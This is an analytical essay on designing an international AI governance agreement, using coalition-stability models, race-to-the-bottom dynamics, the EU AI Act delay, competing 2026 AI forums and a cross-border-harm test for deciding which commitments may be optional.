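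Disagreement caused most of the delay over climate and autonomous weapons, and a single detailed treaty would have run into the same disagreement, so these cases do not show that frameworks are slow by nature. But if the countries that matter most want no binding rules at all, a framework without a protocol on dangerous models would be little better than a declaration. Governments would then do better to negotiate the protocol first, in a small group, than to spend two years on principles.

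### A core and two protocols

The six commitments of the imaginary agreement could fit into three texts that open for signature on the same day:

| Text | Commitments | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | (a) nuclear launch and (c) labels, with general duties to prevent dangerous uses of AI and protect people from arbitrary surveillance | All thirty states |
| Safety protocol | (b) testing and security, and (f) research funding | Any member, with ten extra years for states that have no laboratory |
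| Rights protocol | (d) police facial recognition and (e) children's chatbots | Every member, for at least one of the two |

The camera state would accept (e), the chatbot state would accept (d), and both would join the safety protocol. The poor state would accept both parts of the rights protocol immediately and join the safety protocol with a grace period and money from a common fund, as developing countries did under the Montreal Protocol. On the first day, the four example states would together have 20 commitments in force, as many as under free choice, and the poor state's other two would have a set date for taking effect.

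The bundles also make it harder to drop a commitment just to save effort. A government that wanted to avoid paying for research under (f) would have to give up the testing system too, and no government could refuse both (d) and (e).

To avoid what happened in Geneva, the convention should let two-thirds of its members adopt a new protocol, since the protocol would bind only those that joined. It would enter into force after ten ratifications. An annex to the safety protocol would list the models that need testing. The protocol's parties could update the annex by a two-thirds vote, and the update would bind all of them six months later. A party that could not accept an update could leave the protocol with a year's notice and remain in the convention.

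A country with a leading AI developer could still sign the convention, accept one part of the rights protocol and ignore the safety protocol. The ozone treaties discouraged that kind of choice by banning trade with outsiders, but this design has no comparable penalty yet.

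## Free-riding, races to the bottom and rival AI coalitions

Once a group of states adopts a commitment, each state outside can join, enjoy whatever benefits reach it without joining, or profit from the group's restraint. Their choices largely determine whether opt-outs disappear or spread. Economists and political scientists have made fairly precise predictions about these choices, but they were thinking of borders, taxes and pollution, and some of their predictions fit AI badly.

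### When outsiders join

Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union*, predicts outsiders' behaviour from the kind of benefit a policy produces. The theory classifies benefits by whether members can keep them to themselves, and by whether each extra user adds to the benefit or uses some of it up. It ranks six types of benefit by how strongly they attract outsiders.

Club goods are at one end of the range. They are reserved for members and grow as more states join, and even reluctant states tend to join eventually. Common-pool resources are at the other end. Anyone can use them, and they shrink with use, like fish in the open sea. If a group limits its own catch, outsiders find more fish, so they have a reason to stay out.

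Three of the four EU policies that served as evidence attracted reluctant members: the euro, Schengen and the Dublin Convention, which makes one country responsible for each asylum claim. A country outside the Dublin system could not send applicants back to the responsible member, and people refused by a member could apply again there. The fourth policy, tax harmonisation, made little progress. If ten countries agree on a minimum tax on company profits, an eleventh can keep its rate low and attract their companies. The financial transaction tax later ran into much the same problem.

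The euro fits Kölliker's theory less well than it did in 2001. The euro area grew from 11 countries in 1999 to 21 in 2026, but all the newcomers had a treaty duty to join. Denmark was free to choose and stayed out, and Sweden has stayed out in practice. Voters in both countries had rejected the currency. The theory describes what a country stands to gain, but voters may care more about who controls the currency.

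Commitment (b) in the imaginary AI agreement, on testing and security, would produce several kinds of benefit. Members could reserve shared test certificates for themselves, but outsiders would also benefit from the lower risk of a disaster. AI companies and their investors resemble a common pool, because a country that doesn't require the tests may attract them away from countries that do. Negotiators cannot limit the safety benefit to members, but they can decide how much market access membership provides.

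### Twenty states and a cost of 3.5

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many states will keep to an agreement if nobody can force them to join and members can renegotiate at any time. To illustrate his model, suppose there are 20 identical states. Each state that complies gives up 3.5 units of benefit and produces 1 unit for every state, including itself.

| States complying | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | Total for all 20 |
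|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 66 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 82.5 |
| 19 | 15.5 | 19 | 313.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | – | 330 |

A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each give up 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would stop complying too. The state that left would then get nothing instead of 0.5. A coalition of five is unstable because if one member left, the other four would keep complying, and the departing state's gain would rise from 1.5 to 4.

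Four states therefore comply and 16 free-ride, although all 20 would be much better off if everyone complied. Their combined net benefit is 66 out of a possible 330. In general, the stable number of compliers is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit, and that ratio is 3.5 here.

The model can also produce full participation, but only when there is little to gain from it. If complying cost 19.5 instead of 3.5, a stable agreement would include all 20 states, because any departure would make it worthless to the rest. Each state would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that sovereign states find it hardest to sustain cooperation when they need it most.

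Barrett shows that a large group of governments cannot credibly deter cheating by threatening to stop complying themselves, even if they deal with one another repeatedly. To punish one cheat that had resumed complying, the other 19 states would have to stop complying for a time. Each would get a payoff of 1 during that period instead of 16.5, so they would agree to overlook the offence.

Even states that always keep their promises can free-ride by never signing an agreement. Barrett therefore sees free-riding by outsiders as the main constraint, ahead of cheating by members.

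### Charging outsiders

A state that joins gives up 3.5 and gains 1 from its own compliance, a net loss of 2.5. A penalty of 2.5 on outsiders therefore removes the advantage of staying out. If states join when they lose nothing by it, as Barrett assumes, all 20 will join and none will be penalized. A penalty above 2.5 makes joining better than staying out.

A small coalition may be unable to impose a large enough penalty. Suppose each member can inflict a loss of only 0.2 on each outsider, for example by restricting trade. Four members can then impose a penalty of 0.8, which is far too small, so the coalition stays at four. Twelve members can impose 2.4, which is still slightly too low. Thirteen can impose 2.6, and every remaining state then does better by joining. The same rule can therefore leave the coalition at four or bring in all 20 states, depending on how many start together.

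The economist William Nordhaus proposed this kind of penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, no substantial coalition was stable without a penalty, but fairly small tariffs brought in most regions when the carbon price was moderate. Higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs and attracted fewer members. The Montreal Protocol had already used trade restrictions in a similar way.

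A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty until a set number of states have joined. It protects the first states from having to comply alone, and it has almost no downside. But as a threat against free-riders, it has the same weakness as retaliation. If the 20 states required unanimous participation and one refused, the other 19 could still gain 15.5 each by going ahead, so they would probably change the clause. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses usually help states coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

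The two devices work better together. In the example with a penalty of 0.2 per member, a treaty could start both the duties and the penalty once fourteen states had ratified. No state would then have to comply while the group was too small to put pressure on the others.

Penalties also have drawbacks that the example leaves out. A tariff raises prices for the members' own consumers, and Nordhaus accepted that his proposed tariff would require changes to international trade law. Once a country has refused to join, its trading partners may prefer preserving trade to imposing the penalty.

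### What the model leaves out about AI

Barrett's model assumes that all states are alike, which he acknowledges is untrue of real ones. In AI, the differences between states are so extreme that a coalition's size is a poor measure of how much danger it covers. If the United States and China both stayed out of (b), the tests would miss most of the leading developers, even if every other country joined.

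In the model, each complying state also adds the same amount of benefit. That is reasonable for many pollutants, but with a dangerous AI model that could cause harm worldwide, most of the benefit might depend on the last developer complying. Suppose each of the 20 states gains 20 if all comply and nothing if even one does not. Every state then has a good reason to comply as long as it expects the others to, because refusing would leave it 16.5 worse off. Free-riding is no longer the main problem, but a single government that refuses because it doubts the danger or the others' promises can eliminate the benefit for everyone.

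Two other assumptions fail, with opposite effects on the incentive to join. Barrett's model assumes that the benefits reach everyone, whereas AI agreements could reserve research, chips or market access for members, which would make joining more attractive. But an outsider might win customers and military advantages when its rivals slow down. In that case, each new member would make staying out more tempting, and a fixed penalty of 2.5 would be too low.

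Barrett also assumes that every state can see what the others do. Testing laboratories can examine a model a company hands over, but may not know about one the company keeps for its own use.

*Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) cautions that economists' belief that coalitions will be small rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. Barrett's numbers are therefore more useful for identifying what a treaty has to change than for predicting how many states will join. His argument about credible threats applies more widely, since it requires only a group that would rather carry on without a defector than punish it.

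### How a race lowers safety

In a race to the bottom, competitors' low standards push everyone else to lower theirs. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Each team in the model has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity is 0 if the team does not mind losing and 1 if it regards losing as no better than a disaster.

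When two teams know each other's capability, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is more careful than that, its rival prefers to cut corners and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, the chance falls to 50 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

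More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the leader's advantage shrinks. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between first and second place is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This complicates the usual case for openness, because inspections that can slow a race by confirming that a rival is careful may also speed it up by revealing that the rival is close behind.

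The model helps explain why a leading country might refuse (b) if its closest competitor has opted out. Suppose enmity is 1, the lead is 0.2 and the treaty holds only the leader to full safety. The outsider can win with a safety level just below 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to about 20 per cent, so the one-sided treaty makes the world safer. But the leader loses the race, so its government would probably reject a deal that another country might welcome. An opt-out for a country whose developers are far behind would cause much less trouble.

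Real races are less stark than the model because several companies can sell AI at the same time, customers may pay for reliability, and some safety work improves the product. The model is most relevant where governments believe, rightly or wrongly, that coming first will bring a lasting advantage.

### The EU postpones part of the AI Act

Countries can also race by weakening their regulations. The EU's AI Act is a recent test, because lawmakers postponed some of its main duties. The European Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The change entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the original duties were due.

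The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems. For separate systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The official reasons for the postponement were mostly practical. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standards only in October 2026. On this account, the postponement resembles a capacity-based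 opt-out for everyone, with a fixed end date.

Competition with other countries was also a motive. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, Niestadt (2026) places the proposal within a wider effort to make European companies more competitive. She quotes Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy, which warned that heavy regulation could hold companies back "compared to other blocs". Industry groups welcomed the delay, and some wanted a longer one. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance had also warned against excessive regulation.

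The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, because it regarded the changes as technical. Niestadt reports that consumer and civil liberties groups disagreed and opposed the delay.

The postponement will have some effect even after the new deadlines pass. Under the Act, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies up to 16 more months to put systems on the market under the old conditions and a reason to release products early, which is the behaviour a testing agreement would need to prevent.

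Other parts of the same law are evidence against a race to the bottom. It bans AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and in some cases tools that lack adequate safeguards against such uses. The Commission had proposed freeing companies from the duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but the final text kept a weaker version of that duty. Lawmakers also cut a proposed grace period for labelling AI-made content from six months to four.

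Most of the AI Act's other rules began to apply in August 2026 as planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem.

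The evidence suggests that foreign competition made the EU more willing to delay, but the missing standards were a reason to delay even without that competition, and nobody can tell which mattered more. A second postponement after the standards were ready would be much stronger evidence of a race to the bottom.

Other governments have meanwhile added rules. California passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models in September 2025, and South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. A large market can also raise standards elsewhere, because companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make several versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The effect is less likely where a company can easily switch off a feature in one country, as it often can with software.

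### A coalition that would restrain non-members

Most treaties try to attract outsiders or at least avoid harming them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that would also restrain outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computing power used to train AI, track AI chips and stop research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

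Article I of the draft would bind members in three ways:

- They would not develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to.
- They would help, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent its development in countries outside the agreement.
- Only they could own certain AI chips and factories, or carry out some kinds of AI work under international supervision.

The third rule works like the penalty in Barrett's model, because a country that stays out loses access to advanced chips. The strength of that penalty depends on who makes the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though its policy has changed several times, while China has built up its own industry. A coalition without one of the two countries could impose only a much weaker penalty.

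The second rule goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to acquire them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined that treaty and have nuclear weapons. North Korea built its own after announcing its withdrawal. MIRI's drafters think the world can survive some failures of that kind but might not survive a single failure with superintelligence, so they consider a coalition that merely refrains from helping outsiders too weak.

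Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to non-proliferation as a general approach to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge and hardware spread too easily for governments to contain them, and that restricting AI to a few supervised organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would put more effort into helping society withstand misuse and accidents. Their argument about containment is weaker for the largest training runs, which need many specialised chips, than for small models. It becomes stronger if developers learn to get the same results with less computing power.

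The draft also raises the consent problem in its most serious form, because members would act to stop a state that never accepted the treaty from doing something its own law allows. Refusing to sell it chips is fairly easy to defend, since no country has a general right to buy them. "Reasonable measures" could be read to include sabotage or an attack, but the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. A mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

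MIRI can argue that a country that built superintelligence outside its draft agreement would put people in every other country at risk without their consent. This argument depends on how likely the danger is, and governments disagree about that. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

### The coalitions of 2026

Governments have so far formed looser groups, with overlapping members and few binding duties. The newest is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The signatories include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to the Chinese state news agency (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing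 World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). According to the agreement, WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the wishes of the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023 and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Neither Xinhua report mentions any specific duty members have accepted, so it is too early to say whether WAICO will set rules or mainly share technology and training.

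The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It planned the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The United States objected to the panel.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. The AI summits began that year at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host chooses which countries to invite and drafts a new declaration. The United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris one in 2025. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration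 in February 2026.

| Forum | Who takes part | United States | China | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | All 193 UN members in the Dialogue, 40 experts on the panel | UN member, objected to the panel | Yes | None binding |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom and United States, with the EU | Yes | No | Voluntary code for developers |
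| AI summits | Differs by summit | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Yes | Declarations |
| WAICO | 29 founding members | Not among the founders Xinhua names | Yes | Aims, no specific duties reported |
| Network of AI measurement institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Yes | No | None binding |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | 20 countries and the EU have signed | Signed, not ratified | No | Binding once in force |

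These groups together do not amount to differentiated integration, because no single treaty system joins them. Denmark and Germany have different duties in the EU, but they share a court, a parliament and a large body of law. A member of WAICO and a member of the G7 may share nothing on AI beyond UN membership and a few declarations. No forum on the list has core obligations that bind both the United States and China.

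Rival coalitions also weaken the penalties that could hold either one together. In the example with 20 states, a penalty of 2.5 removes the advantage of staying out. If a second group offers outsiders chips or investment worth 1, the first must raise its penalty to 3.5 to have the same effect. Countries such as Indonesia could use the competition to get better terms. This would benefit them but make strict testing rules harder to spread.

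### One forum or many

In two 2020 papers, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to examine whether governments should centralise AI governance. A central organisation can have more political weight, prevent contradictory rules and save governments the cost of attending many meetings. That cost matters most to poor countries, which may have only a few officials who understand AI. When there are many forums, powerful states can also take a proposal to whichever one is most likely to give them what they want.

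They also found serious drawbacks to centralisation. One large organisation is slow to create and hard to change, and a body with nearly universal membership may have to settle for shallow rules. They thought a well-designed central body could do better than a fragmented system, but a badly designed one could be worse because governments would be stuck with it. They recommended watching whether the existing organisations come into conflict or begin to coordinate.

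In a 2011 paper on climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor made a more positive case for having several forums. They argued that a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily than a single comprehensive treaty, and that different groups can make progress on different parts of a problem. Governments have similar reasons to divide their work on AI among forums, and if one forum stalls, the others can continue. The institutes can compare test methods without waiting for a UN vote, and the Council of Europe can write human rights rules that China would not accept.

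The harm from fragmentation depends on the task. Two groups can run separate training programmes for officials with little harm beyond some duplicated work. If they write incompatible rules for labelling AI-made content, companies will have to support both systems and some labels will disappear when a video crosses between them. Separate channels for warning about a dangerous model are riskier still, because the country that discovers a flaw may belong to one group while the developer is based in the other.

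Governments could connect the groups without merging them. WAICO and the network of institutes could publish their test methods in a common format, run the same tests on an openly available model and compare the results. They could also name contact points for urgent warnings, which would not require them to agree on surveillance or free speech. Experts from both sides could meet through the UN panel. Its findings would not bind either group, which may make cooperation easier for Washington and Beijing to accept but would leave both free to ignore the findings.

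## Cross-border harm as the test of which commitments may be optional

One way to decide which commitments every member of an AI agreement must accept is to ask who is harmed when a state stays out. A commitment may be optional if the harm falls on the people who chose to stay out, but every member should have to accept it if the harm falls on others.

The test compares what happens when a state stays out with what would happen if it took part, and not with the present situation, as Bellamy and Kröger's fairness conditions do.

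### From people to states

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to act against his will only "to prevent harm to others". He thought the adult's own good was a reason to warn or persuade him, but not to compel him. Mill also thought society could go beyond stopping direct injuries and make each person bear a fair share of the work of defending it, since everyone benefits from its protection.

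International law has a similar rule for states. Foster's *Due Regard for Future Generations?* connects it with a Latin maxim that people should use their own property without injuring that of others. In 1941, for example, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. The UN International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* cover harm to "persons, property or the environment", even if the two states don't share a border. The risks covered include a small chance of disaster and a large chance of lesser but still significant harm. The articles deal only with physical consequences, and governments have never turned them into a treaty.

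*Autonomy or Domination?* (Lord, 2021) applies this reasoning to the EU and proposes judging differentiated integration by its externalities. It argues that democracies should often be free to form whatever groups they like to provide club goods, which members can keep to themselves. Public goods and common resources may require limits on opt-outs, because a government cannot meet its obligations to its own citizens if other states undermine what it is trying to protect. Governments can use this standard without first agreeing on values, since they only have to establish whom each choice harms.

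### Schimmelfennig's conditions and four EU crises

Harm to outsiders can also make differentiated integration unworkable. Schimmelfennig argues in *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union* that a group that goes ahead without the others has to be large enough to deal with the problem, and that externalities between its members and the outsiders have to be low. Otherwise, outsiders free-ride on the group or suffer from being left out, and the arrangement is unlikely to last.

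The policy should also be neither constitutional nor redistributive. Constitutional policies concern a union's basic values and institutional rules. Redistributive policies share money, risks or burdens, and they fail when members can opt out, because the countries with the lowest risks leave first. Finally, differentiation is easiest where states have not yet integrated much, as in a new AI agreement.

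Schimmelfennig applies these conditions to four EU crises. Governments did not solve any of them by differentiation.

During the eurozone crisis, which began in 2010, several economists proposed splitting the currency. Roger Bootle wanted a northern monetary union led by Germany. Joseph Stiglitz preferred to reform the euro for everyone, but thought an "amicable divorce" was next best. A split would have left a much smaller currency area and caused heavy losses on both sides, since northern exports would have become more expensive and southern countries would have needed debt relief. A smaller group within the euro could instead have shared the cost of bank failures or unemployment, but healthy northern economies would not have needed that insurance and southern countries could not have afforded it on their own.

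The Schengen crisis of 2015 and 2016 was also about sharing a burden. Most asylum seekers arrived in Greece and Italy, and many went on to Germany or Sweden. Other members refused to accept quotas, and four Central European governments proposed "flexible solidarity", under which each country would decide for itself how to help. The states most in need of help would then have formed a group without those able to provide it. Even the most pessimistic estimate put the cost of breaking up Schengen at 0.2 per cent of national income a year, about a hundredth of what optimistic forecasts expected from a collapse of the euro. The need to share the burden was therefore a bigger obstacle to a split than the cost. In 2024 the EU adopted a reform that requires members to contribute but lets them choose whether to take in asylum seekers, pay or help in other ways.

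Before the 2016 Brexit referendum, Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, asked the EU for limits on free movement, including a four-year restriction on benefits for workers from other EU countries. These limits would probably have had little effect on migration, and the policy was neither constitutional nor redistributive. But Cameron wanted to loosen a commitment that already bound Britain, so he needed the consent of the 27 other governments. They feared that if they agreed, every member would ask to leave the part of the single market it liked least. They offered an "emergency brake" on benefits that any member could request, and British voters then chose to leave the EU.

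The rule-of-law crisis is the most important of the four for the harm test. Governments in Hungary (from 2010) and Poland (from 2015) attacked the independence of their courts. Schimmelfennig sees no problem of group size or externalities here, because a country's ability to respect the rule of law does not directly depend on how many others do. Yet he thinks the rule of law cannot be optional. The governments that caused the concern would be the first to opt out, and the EU depends on national courts to enforce its law. The EU eventually began withholding money. Its Court upheld a law that allows this, and in December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary.

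Bellamy and Kröger (2021), in *How the EU can counter democratic backsliding in its member states*, argue that backsliding in one member state harms the others. A government that dismantles democracy still votes on laws that apply to every member, and it may misuse common funds or apply common rules unfairly. These harms come from shared institutions, so they would be weaker in an AI agreement that had few such institutions.

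Schimmelfennig chose the four cases to illustrate the limits of differentiation, so they cannot show how often it fails. In 2023, Schimmelfennig and Tekin reached the same judgment about the EU's crises. The Ukraine loan of 2026 is a partial exception, because the three members that stayed out had economies small enough for the rest to manage without them. Apparently, a redistributive policy can survive opt-outs by states that would have contributed little.

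### Weakest link, sum of efforts and best effort

Even when harm crosses borders, a single opt-out may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analyzed this for individuals, and Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, applied the same analysis to states. The examples below come from a review of Barrett's book by Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*.

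| Kind of public good | What determines the result | Example | Effect of one opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating polio | It can cancel everyone else's work |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of contributions | Slowing climate change | The loss depends on the state's size |
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Diverting an asteroid | None, if another state does the job |

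A core is most valuable for weakest-link goods, which are also the goods on which states have the least reason to free-ride. A state that neglects its part of a weakest-link effort lowers the result for itself too, whereas when the result depends on a single best effort, every state can wait for another to make it. Hirshleifer concluded that people underprovide a public good mainly when the best effort decides the result, and much less when the weakest does. Experiments reported by Harrison and Hirshleifer in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported this prediction, though the participants were not governments.

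Some states will still refuse a weakest-link commitment because they lack the means to carry it out. Anomaly points out that weakest-link goods give every country a reason to support the others' development. In the imaginary agreement, richer members would protect themselves by paying for the poor state's laboratory.

### Twenty states and one leak

Suppose 20 states each have a developer with a dangerous AI model, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of a leak that causes a worldwide disaster. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the leaks are independent, so a leak in one state does not change the chance of a leak in another.

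The chance that none of the 20 states has a leak during the year is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 18.2 per cent. If one state opts out of (b), on testing and security, and its own risk rises to 10 per cent, the chance that nothing leaks falls to 0.99¹⁹ × 0.90, or 74.4 per cent, and the chance of disaster rises to 25.6 per cent.

If a disaster would hurt all 20 states equally, the 19 that did not opt out bear 95 per cent of the additional expected harm. To bring the total risk back to 18.2 per cent, each of the 19 would have to halve its own risk. Even if they eliminated their own risk entirely, a 10 per cent chance of disaster would remain from the state that opted out.

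This is a weakest-link problem in the sense that one leak anywhere is enough. The probability of a leak still depends on all 20 states, so better security in any of them helps. Improvements are probably cheapest in the careless state, which has not yet taken the others' precautions.

Real leaks would not be independent. If all the developers used the same faulty software, their leaks would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower than 18.2 per cent. On the other hand, thieves look for the easiest target, so a careless state would attract attacks that might have failed elsewhere.

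Most countries have no leading AI developer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) warns that calling safety a shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and the states with the most power over them.

### Sorting the six commitments

The test gives a clear answer for three of the imaginary agreement's commitments. Negotiators would have to divide the other three between the core and the options.

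| Commitment | Who bears the harm if a state stays out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Human decision on nuclear launch | People in every country | Core |
| (b) Testing and security | People in every country | Core |
| (c) Labels on AI-made content | Audiences at home and abroad | Core for tools available abroad, otherwise optional |
| (d) No live facial recognition by police | Mostly people in that country | Optional for use at home, core rules on exports |
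| (e) Limits on children's chatbots | Mostly children in that country | Optional at home, core duty to respect other countries' rules |
| (f) Research funding | Nobody directly, though others pay more | Optional |

Nuclear war is the clearest case of cross-border harm that justifies a mandatory commitment. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the commitment depends on their signatures. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that rivals can accept at least the principle.

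An earlier theft shows how far a leak under (b) could spread. In May 2017, attackers used a hacking technique stolen from the US National Security Agency to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain. Thieves can copy an AI model in the same way, and its owner cannot recover all the copies.

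The poor state's grace period for (b) passes the test as long as it ends when a large developer moves there. If (b) has to go into a separate protocol because several governments refuse it, the governments that accept it should press outsiders harder to join that protocol than any other.

Labels are harder to classify because online content crosses borders immediately. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. US share prices dipped for a few minutes, and a television channel in India reported the explosion as news. One missing label usually does much less damage than that, and each label helps a little, so (c) mostly resembles an aggregate effort.

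Labels on some content can also make the rest look more trustworthy. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers were more likely to believe the false headlines that had none. If the same happens with AI labels, unlabelled videos from a large country that ignored (c) would become more convincing abroad. The core should therefore require labels from any tool that people in other countries can use or whose output is meant for them. A state could decide for itself whether to require labels from other tools, such as one that only its own schools use.

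Live facial recognition mainly affects people who live where the police use it, and some visitors. The test therefore lets the state using it stay out of (d), much as Denmark and Ireland are outside the AI Act's limits on police. But companies also sell such tools abroad. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found governments using AI for surveillance in at least 75 countries. Chinese companies supplied the technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32.

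Use at home can affect sales abroad. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese facial recognition companies with police contracts developed more new products and became more likely to export. A country's domestic choice can therefore make surveillance cheaper elsewhere. This effect is too indirect to justify forbidding the cameras at home, since the buyer's government decides how to use what it buys. But it does justify a core rule requiring exporters to get a licence, and governments to refuse one when they have good reason to expect the buyer to use the tool for persecution.

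A similar division works for companion chatbots. A country may let parents decide whether their children use them, but a company based there can offer an app to children anywhere. The core commitments should require the company to follow the rules of the country where the child lives, and require the company's government to help enforce them. Both countries then keep their own policies. This depends on companies knowing where users are and how old they are, which they often can't determine reliably.

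Research funding is optional under the test because a state endangers no one by refusing to pay. Safety research also partly resembles a single-best-effort good, since one country's discovery can help all the others. Such goods are the most likely to lack funding. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might fund some safety work alone because they would gain enough from it themselves, although acting separately could intensify the race between them. They also warn that some safety research improves AI capabilities, so members may not want to share all of it.

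An argument from Mill supports requiring some payment anyway. If safety research is part of a common defence, each state owes a fair share of its cost. A small contribution scaled to income would meet that duty. But refusing to help is less serious than causing harm, and keeping a state in the agreement on nuclear weapons is worth more than its research money.

### Almost everything affects someone abroad

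Critics can object that hardly any national choice is purely domestic. If a state opts out of limits on police cameras, the cameras also film foreign visitors, police elsewhere may be tempted to follow its example, and companies that make privacy tools lose customers there. If all of these effects count as cross-border harm, almost no commitment can be optional.

Mill considered the same objection to his principle for individuals, writing that "no person is an entirely isolated being". He answered that society may step in when someone causes definite damage, or "a definite risk of damage", to others, but should tolerate vaguer and more remote effects for the sake of freedom. He gave little weight to the danger of a bad example, reasoning that people who see a harmful practice usually see its consequences too.

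International environmental law sets a similar threshold. ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* explains that states must avoid significant harm to their neighbours, who have to tolerate anything less. For AI, the threshold should account for both the severity and the likelihood of harm, so that a 1 per cent chance of a worldwide disaster counts as significant but the near certainty of a few tourists passing a police camera does not.

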